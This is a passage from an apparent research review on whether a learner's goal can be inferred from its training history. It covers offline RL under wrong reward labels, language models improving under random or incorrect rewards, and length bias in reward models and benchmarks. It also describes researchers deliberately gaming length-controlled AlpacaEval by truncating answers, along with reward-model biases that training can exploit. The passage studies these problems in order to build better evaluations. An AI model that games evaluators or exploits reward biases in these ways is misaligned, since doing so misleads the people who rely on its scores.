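| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |

On Hopper's medium dataset, an agent trained with reward labels that penalized running forward and staying upright was better at both than an agent trained with the true labels. It also far outperformed behavioural cloning, so imitation alone can't explain the result.

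An offline algorithm can't check what happens outside its data, so most such algorithms are pessimistic and assume the worst about it. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were maximizing the labelled reward under the constraint of never leaving the states and actions in the data. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

Suppose the algorithm assigns a value of −200 to leaving the data and γ is 0.99. If every label is zero, the expected return is about −73 for an agent that leaves after 100 steps, about −10 for one that leaves after 300 steps, and 0 for one that never leaves. If every label is −1, the return is −100 for staying forever and −200 for leaving at once, so the agent still does better to stay.

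### What the dataset contributes

Trying to stay within the data leads to good behaviour only with certain kinds of data. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings are mostly the good ones. To keep going as long as possible, an agent has to follow recorded behaviour that didn't lead to a fall. Li and colleagues call this a length bias, and it is especially clear in Hopper's medium data, where the score is almost proportional to episode length.

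The researchers strengthened this effect by removing the final steps, in which the robot falls, from the Hopper and Walker2d data with wrong labels, because otherwise the agent could have stayed within the data by falling. But removing the falls gives the agent information about the task. On the weakest Hopper dataset, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true labels and all the data, 18.8 with the true labels and no falls, and 22.6 with zero labels and no falls. Most of the apparent advantage of the zero labels therefore came from removing the falls.

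The same comparison explains some of the failures. On Walker2d's medium data, the algorithm CQL scored 81.4 with the true labels but only 2.0 with zeros. It scored 2.1 with the true labels once the falls were gone, so the wrong labels did not cause the failure.

Expert data work for a different reason. If every recording shows an expert doing the task, an agent that stays within the data does what the expert does. The agent then succeeds because the recordings contain goal-specific information, even though the labels contain none.

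The manipulation datasets contain similar information. For each task, the researchers recorded 10 attempts by a program written for the task and 100 by a noisy version of it. They treated success as a final state in which the agent can stay forever, while failed attempts timed out after 500 steps. CQL, trained only on attempts to open a drawer, opened it in 84% of tests with negated labels and 78% with the true labels. But when the task was to open a door, CQL succeeded in 82% of tests with the true labels, 7% with labels of zero and none with negated labels.

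The labels matter more when the data contain several ways to survive. Hopper's medium-replay data come from many stages of a policy's training, so they are the closest of these datasets to a learner's history. ATAC did much worse on them with any of the wrong labels than with the true ones. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so there is no length bias. On its medium data, training with wrong labels led to about the same score as behavioural cloning. On a mixture of medium and expert data, CQL learned to run with both true and negated labels, but it ran faster with the true ones, scoring 75.2 compared with 42.4. The lower score is about what behavioural cloning achieved on the medium data alone.

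The agents had some indirect help from the true reward. For four of the five algorithms, Li and colleagues tuned the settings that control the degree of pessimism, choosing for each dataset and type of label the values that gave the best true score in trial runs. They then reported results from new runs with those values. Someone who didn't know the true reward couldn't have tuned the settings this way.

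These results don't apply directly to T-REX, which trained its final agents by letting them act in the environment. Nothing in standard online training keeps an agent near recorded behaviour, so with negated labels it could explore ways to fall. The results matter most for studies that infer a reward and then train an offline agent on it, because the dataset and the algorithm's pessimism could produce a good score even if the inferred reward were worthless.

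Li and colleagues propose checking for this by training on all three kinds of wrong label and taking the lowest true score, J_min. If J* is the best achievable score, their measure of the dataset's bias is

J* / (J* − J_min)

and it is infinite if J_min reaches J*. Taking J* as 100, the measure is about 12 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's. A researcher testing an inferred reward should prefer the HalfCheetah data, where a good score depends more on the reward.

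### Two learners with opposed goals

Comparing an inferred reward with curiosity or with wrong labels shows whether the reward adds anything to generic skill, but not whether it contains the learner's particular goal. A more direct test would train learners with opposed goals in one environment, infer a reward from each learner's history, and see what a new agent does with each reward.

The maze of red and blue gems would suit this test. Half the learners earn a reward only for red gems and half only for blue, and everything else about their training is the same. The observer ranks each learner's checkpoints by time and infers a reward with the same method for all of them. New agents then train from scratch on the inferred rewards, in mazes with the gems in new positions so that copying a learner's route doesn't help. Suppose they collect these average numbers of gems:

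| Reward inferred from | Red gems | Blue gems |
|---|---|---|
| Red-seekers | 8 | 2 |
| Blue-seekers | 3 | 7 |

The red-seekers' reward leads to 5 more red gems than the blue-seekers' reward, and the blue-seekers' reward leads to 5 more blue gems. The average of these differences, here 5, measures how much goal-specific information the rewards contain. If both rewards depended only on generic skill, both kinds of agent would collect the same number of each gem, perhaps 6 red and 4 blue because the red ones are easier to reach. The average difference would then be 0, even though every agent had collected plenty of gems.

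With ten learners, the researcher can also count how many of the new agents favour the right colour. If each had an even chance of doing so, at least nine would do so only about 1% of the time. The experiment also needs agents trained on the true rewards, because otherwise a failure might only mean the maze is too hard to learn.

An inferred reward could pass this test and still suffer from the confound. An agent trained on the red-seeker's inferred reward from the earlier example would choose a red gem over a blue one whenever the two were equally easy to get, but it would still give up red gems to live longer. Some of the test mazes should therefore place the gems near hazards. The researcher can then compare how much survival time the new agent and an agent trained on the true reward each risk for a gem of the right colour.

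Existing benchmarks could support versions of this test. An Ant robot could learn to run east or west, which should be about equally hard for a robot with four similar legs. The manipulation tasks that Li and colleagues used include opening and closing a drawer, opening and closing a window, and locking and unlocking a door. In each pair, the arm needs much the same skills to produce opposite results. The drawer would have to start half open for both goals, since an agent facing a fully open drawer can only close it.

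None of the studies in this section ran the full test. Brown and colleagues gave all the learners in each robot task the same goal. Berseth and colleagues gave Tetris agents different target pictures, but didn't try to infer the pictures from the agents' progress. Li and colleagues trained agents on opposite labels without inferring a reward from either. It is unclear whether anyone has published all the steps together.

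## Language models that improve under unrelated or wrong rewards

Some offline agents do well under wrong reward labels because their data already contain good behaviour. Large language models can show a similar effect. They acquire most of their abilities in pretraining, by learning to predict text, and developers often then train them further by reinforcement learning. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried rewards that ignored or contradicted the correct answer, and some models improved nearly as much as they did with the usual reward.

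### Five rewards and one test

Shao and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four answers score 1 and the other two score 0, the first two have an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

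The table gives the gains on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, after 300 training steps. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems.

| Reward | What earns 1 point | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
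| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the incorrect-answer reward, the researchers kept only training questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong. They suggest this reward may still help because many wrong labels are close to the true value, or because the model has to produce a readable answer to match any label. Neither reason applies to the random reward, which gave similar gains when the chance of a point was 0.1%, 30% or 70%. It had no effect when the chance was zero, since every answer then has the same reward.

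The wrong rewards helped less on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than all the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

### Models that gained little

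Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. The OLMo 2 models gained substantially only when correct answers were rewarded. Llama 3 models mostly stayed level or got worse under the format, incorrect and random rewards.

The researchers attribute the difference to pretraining. Before the extra training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it and had to guess the output. It solved 60.9% of the problems on which it wrote code and 28.0% of the rest. Training on the format, incorrect or random reward raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. Averaged over all five rewards, 58.3% of the gain in accuracy came from problems on which the model switched from words to code.

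Changing the prompt had a similar effect without any training. When the researchers made every answer begin by proposing to use Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code doesn't fully explain the gains from training, because when they withheld the reward from any answer containing code, the format reward stopped helping but the incorrect-answer reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500.

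Writing code resembles a generic skill for Qwen2.5-Math-7B because it raises the score and becomes more common under several unrelated rewards. But it hurts Llama's performance, so an observer can't use the same list of generic skills for every learner.

### What moves a model under random rewards

A random reward gives every answer an average advantage of zero, so it can't by itself favour code or correct answers. Shao and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes from clipping, a rule in GRPO that removes the incentive to raise the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) by more than 20% in one update. A token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, although some runs did well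 by chance. Shao and colleagues offered this explanation tentatively in 2025 and made it their main one in a February 2026 revision.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the effect of random rewards to the algorithm. In their experiments, performance stayed flat under two simpler algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, but could rise or fall considerably under GRPO and PPO. On a toy problem unrelated to language, GRPO drifted towards the choices that were more likely at the start, while a basic policy-gradient method did not.

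Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree that clipping explains the improvement. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. This comparison is not decisive, because a small effect that is always in the same direction can outweigh a larger one that averages zero. Their stronger evidence is that accuracy often improved with clipping turned off and sometimes declined with it on.

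Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit more. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, they calculate how much encouragement the correct answers lose, on average, when random rewards replace correct ones:

expected loss = n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, but it is also 1.75 if only 2 are correct. In every case, the loss equals the total encouragement that correct rewards would have given. The formula may explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but it doesn't explain why those scores rise.

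Their evidence for the role of model strength is also mixed. Random rewards improved a version of Llama distilled from a stronger reasoning model about as much as they improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but did not produce similar gains in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Shao and colleagues had found that the 1.5B model did improve, after a slower start.

### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a benchmark released after Qwen2.5.

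Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that memorisation explains the earlier gains, because a model that was simply good at mathematics should have improved on the new problems under those rewards too. But the new problems require long calculations with exact decimal answers, and Qwen's accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. Chen and colleagues would expect random rewards to do little on a task that is hard for the model.

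Their own counterexample, a distilled Llama, doesn't rule out memorization either, because they report that both its base model and its teacher showed signs of having MATH-500 in their training data.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when questions came in the official chat format, which was not in their pretraining data. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outscore the original model given ordinary prompting with worked examples.

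Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found correct labels in training data that earlier work had described as entirely mislabelled. After they removed these, models trained on the remaining data scored 8–10% worse than models trained on clean data, so a model's score can partly reflect whether its reward was correct.

### The same answers, two learners

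Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the closest test of how a learner's starting point matters. They took two checkpoints of one OLMo 2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had started using more curated, task-focused text. They trained both on the same stored answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

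| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint that learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Accuracy of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain gains on newly generated problems. The best runs are much less typical than the averages, and finding them requires checking accuracy, which reintroduces information about the correct answers.

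Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs still raised a later checkpoint's accuracy on real test problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The improvement apparently required a cue about the kind of task, but not an actual problem.

A checkpoint's starting accuracy was a poor guide to how much it could improve. When the researchers rewarded correct answers, two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. An observer might take the larger improvement as a sign of a different reward, although the reward was the same.

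*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Each of the rival explanations could account for some of the gains. All of them involve something the model had acquired before training on the new reward, and that alone can mislead an observer who tries to infer the reward from the model's progress.

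### What a rising score reveals

Under a random reward, every policy has the same expected return, so no change to the model can increase it. Its checkpoints may still improve at solving mathematics problems, as if it were being trained to solve them. An observer who ranked later checkpoints as better would then wrongly infer a reward for correct answers. With the incorrect-answer reward, she would infer nearly the opposite of what the model was rewarded for on its training questions.

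How much an observer can infer from a rising score depends on the model. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rises by 20 points, the observer learns little about whether its reward was correct or random, since either could produce the rise. The same rise in an OLMo 2 model would be better evidence of correct rewards, at least for the version that Shao and colleagues tested. A summary published with the *Spurious Rewards* paper at a 2026 conference recommends training on unrelated rewards as a control. This would serve the same purpose for a language model as the constant-reward baseline did in the Atari games.

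### The ratio between two checkpoints

An observer who can compute a model's probabilities can look at more than its score. Let x be a question and y an answer. The log-probability ratio between a later checkpoint and an earlier one gives an implicit reward:

r̂(x, y) = β ln [π_late(y | x) / π_early(y | x)]

An answer gets a positive value if it became more likely and a negative one if it became less likely. To see why this could be a reward, suppose training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of the later policy from the earlier one. The best policy then satisfies

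π_late(y | x) ∝ π_early(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Taking logarithms recovers r(x, y), up to a constant for each question. Jacq and colleagues inverted a step of learning in a similar way, but with an entropy bonus instead of closeness to the earlier policy. For a single small update, Chen and colleagues derive a similar relation, in which each token's log ratio is roughly the step size times the token's advantage.

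The formula assumes training can change the probability of each answer separately. In a real network, the probabilities of different answers depend on shared parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. The ratio reflects all these changes, whether or not the reward favors them.

The test results from Shao and colleagues show how large the effect can be. The table uses accuracy and the share of answers with code after 150 training steps. It estimates the implicit reward for correctness by treating all correct answers as one option and all wrong answers as another, with β set to 1. The difference between their log ratios is then the change in the log odds of a correct answer. The last column gives the same estimate for code.

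| Training reward | Accuracy | Answers with code | Implicit reward for correctness | Implicit reward for code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 65% | – | – |
| Correct answer | 78.2% | 47% | 1.30 | −0.72 |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 72% | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| Incorrect answer | 73.6% | 86% | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Format | 71.4% | 93% | 0.94 | 2.00 |
| Random | 65.0% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The implicit reward for correctness is positive in every row, including the one where training rewarded only wrong answers. General mathematical ability rose under all five rewards, and the ratio doesn't distinguish that rise from a preference for being correct.

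The last column is more informative. Only the correct-answer reward made code less common, because the model became better at solving problems in words. An observer who saw only the first row would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had been penalised for writing code.

### Pairs ranked by the strength of the model

Some developers create preference data by assuming that a stronger model gives a better answer. The survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) describes one such method, ALMoST. ALMoST collects answers from models of different sizes, with different prompts, and ranks an answer higher if it came from a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt. The developers then train a reward model on the ranked pairs, without any human judging the individual answers.

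*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), which introduced the method, checked these assumptions by having GPT-4 compare the models' answers with those of a fixed 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models won more often, and adding examples helped a little. But a 7-billion-parameter model with a well-designed prompt beat a 30-billion-parameter model with an ordinary prompt, so ranking by size alone would have put those two in the wrong order.

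*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between a weak preferred answer and an even weaker rejected one, and can end up giving better answers than either. The hope in reward extrapolation is the same.

Such pairs are poor evidence of a learner's goal. Suppose two models of different sizes have been trained to be polite and are equally polite. They then differ mostly in accuracy and fluency, and the larger model would be better at both whatever its developers wanted. A reward model trained on these pairs may be very useful for improving another model but contain almost no information about the preference the two models share.

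### One factor behind many benchmark scores

If one general ability raises most scores, a weak and a strong model will differ mainly in that ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested for such an ability with principal component analysis, comparing the components of real benchmark scores with those of random data of the same shape. One component was large, a second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second seemed to combine strength at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics. "Claudiness" refers to this second component and is named after Anthropic's Claude models.

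In a later analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Squaring these correlations suggests that a typical pair shares about 62% of the variation in rank within a category and 46% across categories. The number of factors behind this shared variation is less settled. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts an earlier study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one.

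Tests meant to measure a model's values can reflect the same ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared AI safety benchmarks with a general capability score and found that around half correlated strongly with it, including the tests of alignment and truthfulness. An observer who saw truthfulness scores rise from one model to the next might infer that the developers had begun to reward truthfulness, when the newer model just knew more. Tests of bias and calibration correlated much less with capability, and tests of sycophancy had a significant negative correlation. A change in one of these scores would be harder to explain by general improvement, though a low correlation can also mean that a test is noisy.

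These correlations are across models with different developers, sizes and training data, so they don't describe one learner's history. Epoch AI also warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations between benchmarks over a long period. Within one training run, the model's size stays fixed and its abilities may grow at different times, as the two OLMo 2 checkpoints with equal scores suggest. Finding out whether one factor dominates a learner's progress would require running the same benchmarks on many checkpoints from a single run.

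## Comparing trajectories of equal competence

An early and a late trajectory from the same learner usually differ mostly in generic skill. An observer could use competence matching, which compares only trajectories that show equal skill, so that the remaining differences are more likely to reflect the goal. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare smokers with non-smokers of the same age.

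No published study seems to have applied competence matching to a learner's history. The nearest evidence comes from reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They often favour long answers, and researchers have tried several ways to correct this.

### The procedure

Competence matching takes five steps:

1. Choose measures of generic skill, such as steps survived and cells visited.
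2. Pair trajectories from different stages of training that agree on these measures, within some tolerance.
3. Decide which trajectory in each pair is better. With no other information, the observer picks the later one.
4. Fit a reward to the matched pairs with the ranking loss.
5. Train a new agent on that reward and test it where skill and goal conflict, such as in a maze where the gems lie beside hazards.

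The third step assumes that a learner keeps getting better at pursuing its goal even in runs where its generic skill looks unchanged.

In the earlier maze example, the red-seeker improved by 2 standard deviations in steps survived, 2 in cells visited, 1.4 in red gems and 0.4 in blue gems. Suppose the observer now finds an early run that lasted unusually long. The numbers are again invented.

| Run | Steps survived | Cells visited | Red gems | Blue gems |
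|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary early run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Long early run | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary late run | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Late run minus long early run | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The matched pair differs only in gems, so the ranking loss puts all the weight on them. Red gets 94% of the squared weight, and the cosine similarity between the inferred and true rewards rises from 0.44 to 0.97. If the blue-seeker's matched pair is the mirror image, the cosine similarity between the two learners' inferred rewards falls from 0.90 to −0.47.

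The negative weight on blue gems is a mistake. The red-seeker doesn't mind blue gems and collects fewer of them only because it spends its steps on red ones. An agent trained on this reward might step around a blue gem in its path.

The match also has to be close. If the late run were ahead by 0.2 on both generic features, with the same difference in gems, those features would get 11% of the squared weight, and with a lead of 0.5 they would get 42%. These errors would cancel out over many pairs if they were equally likely in both directions, but late runs are usually longer, so the late run will tend to be the longer one within whatever tolerance the observer allows.

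### Finding runs that match

Runs of equal skill are easiest to find within a single checkpoint, but those runs have no time order by which to rank them. D-REX, by Brown and colleagues, has the same limit because it treats trajectories with equal noise as equally good. A judge who knew the goal could rank such runs, but an observer with access to that judge would have little need to infer the goal.

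The observer therefore has to pair runs from different checkpoints, and matches become rarer as the checkpoints get further apart. Suppose the learner improves steadily and the run lengths at each checkpoint follow a bell curve. With the scaling in the example, the standard deviation within a checkpoint is about 0.8, and only about 1 early run in 140 lasts as long as the average late run. Matches are easier to find around the halfway length of 1.5, since about 11% of early runs last at least that long and about 11% of late runs last no longer. Run lengths at neighbouring checkpoints overlap much more, but the learner's pursuit of its goal changes less between them.

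A long early run may also be long because of luck. Suppose a learner is rewarded only for exploring, and most hazards lie near the red gems. While the learner is still clumsy, it survives for a long time mainly when it happens to wander among the blue gems, so a long early run might be (2.5, 2.5, 0.3, 1.3). Its skilful late runs pass the hazards safely and pick up both colours equally, at (2.5, 2.5, 0.8, 0.8). The matched difference is (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5), so the observer would wrongly infer that the learner prefers red gems. More pairs wouldn't help, because most long early runs depend on the same kind of luck.

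An observer who can run the checkpoints herself could slow the hazards for the early checkpoint until its average run lasts as long as the late checkpoint's. She could then compare typical runs instead of lucky ones, but the two checkpoints would no longer face the same maze.

### What matching leaves undecided

Matched pairs give no information about the value of the feature they are matched on. If they are matched on survival, a linear fit that starts from zero leaves the weight on survival at zero, which is correct for the red-seeker. A neural network could still end up rewarding every step, as in the Atari experiments, and an agent trained on that reward might then prolong its episodes.

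A reward weight of zero on survival is wrong for a learner whose reward includes survival itself, and matching trajectories on survival discards the evidence for this. If survival is the only thing the learner is rewarded for, the remaining differences between matched trajectories are noise, but the fit will still produce a reward from them.

Tien and colleagues ran into a related problem in their robot feeding task. Removing features irrelevant to the true reward didn't seem to help, because the feature that misled the network, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, was part of the true reward.

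Matching also leaves in the effects of skills that the observer doesn't measure. Suppose the late agents have also become better at grabbing gems, which adds 0.5 to both colours. The red-seeker's matched difference becomes (0, 0, 1.3, 0.3), and the cosine between the two learners' inferred rewards rises from −0.47 to 0.44. The observer could also match on grabbing, but each extra measure leaves fewer pairs to compare. Matching on the total number of gems, the obvious measure of grabbing, would also remove part of the difference that comes from the goal.

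### Noisy labels and larger datasets

Matched trajectories are closer in quality than most pairs, so ranking them by time is wrong more often. Suppose the number of red gems varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.8. In ordinary pairs, where the average gap is 1.4 gems, the late run has fewer red gems than the early one about 11% of the time. In matched pairs, where the average gap is 0.8, this happens 24% of the time. Ranking methods often avoid pairs that are close in quality, as D-REX did in its robot tasks by discarding pairs with similar noise levels, but matching depends on them.

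With a linear reward and enough pairs, these errors average out. They may do more harm when the reward is a neural network. Tien and colleagues simulated a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model and so makes mistakes mostly on close pairs. Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. Rewards learned from these labels predicted the preferences in unseen pairs at least as well as rewards learned from perfect labels, but they produced far worse policies. Adding more of these comparisons seemed to make the policies even worse.

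If matched pairs are scarce and noisy, an observer might instead collect many ordinary pairs and hope that the learned reward won't depend on the correlated features. Tien and colleagues tested this with perfect labels and three dataset sizes. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded.

| Task | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
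| Reaching a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

More data helped considerably in feeding and very little in the other two tasks, although accuracy on unseen pairs was at least 92.8% in all three with the largest datasets. In every case, the learned reward gave a higher total to the policy trained on it than to the far better policy trained on the true reward. The problem was therefore the learned reward, and training the policy for longer wouldn't have fixed it. A simulated moon landing gave the same result.

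HalfCheetah was the exception. Under the rewards learned from the two larger datasets, the policy trained on the true reward scored about as high as the policy trained on the learned reward, or higher. Tien and colleagues attributed this to the simplicity of the task, in which the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

More pairs from the same source repeat the same correlations. Tien and colleagues also collected new comparisons from each newly trained policy, for 50 rounds, and the problem persisted. Matching trajectories by competence changes which pairs the network is trained on, so it might help where more data does not, but Tien and colleagues didn't test it.

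Matching also can't help if the network receives no information about the goal. When the feeding robot's reward network no longer received information about what happened to the food, the trained policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food.

### Adjusting for skill by regression

Regression adjustment keeps all the pairs and estimates how they would have differed at equal skill. In the maze example, the long early run has 2 more units of survival and coverage than the ordinary early run, and 0.6 more gems of each colour, so each unit adds 0.3 gems of each colour. The ordinary late run is also 2 units ahead of the ordinary early run, so skill accounts for 0.6 of its lead in each colour. Subtracting this from the lead of (1.4, 0.4) leaves (0.8, −0.2), the same answer as matching.

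Runs from a single checkpoint have no time order, but they share a policy, so comparing them shows how gem counts rise with survival while the learner's habits stay fixed.

The answer depends on which runs we use for that estimate. A late agent heads for red gems, so each unit of survival and coverage might bring it 0.6 red gems and 0.2 blue ones. With these figures, the remaining difference is only (0.2, 0). Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the two agents in long runs and the second in short runs, where the late agent has little time to act on its preference.

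Fitting a reward to ordinary pairs and then deleting the weights on survival and coverage isn't enough. The remaining weights, (1.4, 0.4), would still reflect the gems that the learner collected only because it lived longer.

Regression can also hide a lack of evidence. If every early run is shorter than every late run, an observer who tries to match them by length will find no pairs. A regression will still give an answer by assuming that the trend among short runs continues among long ones. Locally weighted regression, which *CoLD* (2025) lists among the corrections for answer length, falls between the two approaches because it relies mostly on answers of similar length.

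### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, compared regression with a rougher form of matching. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a language model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The judge tends to prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues fitted its choices with a logistic regression:

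P(model preferred) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large. Setting the term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if the answers were equally long.

Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked to be concise or detailed. Afterwards, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the evidence for a real improvement is borderline (p = 0.07).

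The alternative was to calculate separate win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then average the two.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise and detailed prompts | Points gained by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Separate averages for longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

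Dubois and colleagues gamed the comparison by cutting a model's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. When long and short answers are averaged separately, the few long ones can count for as much as all the short ones. Regression is also vulnerable, because it can attribute the bad results to shortness. Without a safeguard, regression raised the model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on the size of the length term lowered this to 12.2%.

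A learner's history can show the same pattern without any cheating. Failed runs end quickly, and few runs from early in learning are long, so correcting for length may discount the failures and rely heavily on a few lucky runs.

Dubois and colleagues could check their correction against human votes. An observer who doesn't know the learner's goal has no such standard, so can't easily tell whether an adjustment has removed too much.

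### Reward models that control for length

In work on reward models, the closest method to matching is balancing the training data by length. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) credits Singhal and colleagues with this idea, among others. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the data changes Singhal and colleagues tried either made the reward model less accurate or left a clear correlation with length.

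ODIN separates length from quality inside the reward model. The network produces a length score and a quality score, and the ranking loss applies to their sum. Further losses push the first score to correlate with length and the second not to. Developers then train the language model on the quality score alone.

This almost eliminated the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ fell from 0.422 to 0.008), while accuracy on unseen pairs dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But when the shorter answer was better, ODIN scored it higher only 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for an ordinary reward model. The longer answer was better in 66% of the test pairs, so ODIN must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all the test pairs.

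This can be true even when the correlation is near zero, because the correlation pools answers to different questions, while each choice is between two answers to the same question. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, warn that corrections that work on pooled data may not work for choices between answers to the same question. An observer of a learner should likewise check that skill is equal in each pair of trajectories, since equal averages over the whole dataset don't guarantee it.

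*ODIN* also used matching to evaluate the trained language models. Eight students compared answers from models whose average answer lengths were similar, and preferred the models trained with ODIN.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using wrong answers that averaged 184 words, concise correct answers that averaged 171 and wordy correct answers that averaged 477. An older model often scored the wordy correct answer above the wrong one, but did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise. Comparing answers of similar length showed that its apparent ability to recognise correct answers was mostly a preference for longer ones. Several newer models, trained on data meant to remove the bias towards long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

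To correct both errors, Fein and colleagues compared wordy and concise correct answers to the same question, found the direction in which the network's internal activations differed, and removed it. This method holds quality fixed and varies the nuisance variable, wordiness, which is the reverse of competence matching. The equivalent for a learner would be pairs of runs that serve the goal equally well but differ in skill, and an observer would need to know the goal to find them.

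### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Removing one skill from the inferred reward can shift the emphasis to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its score on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the shift.

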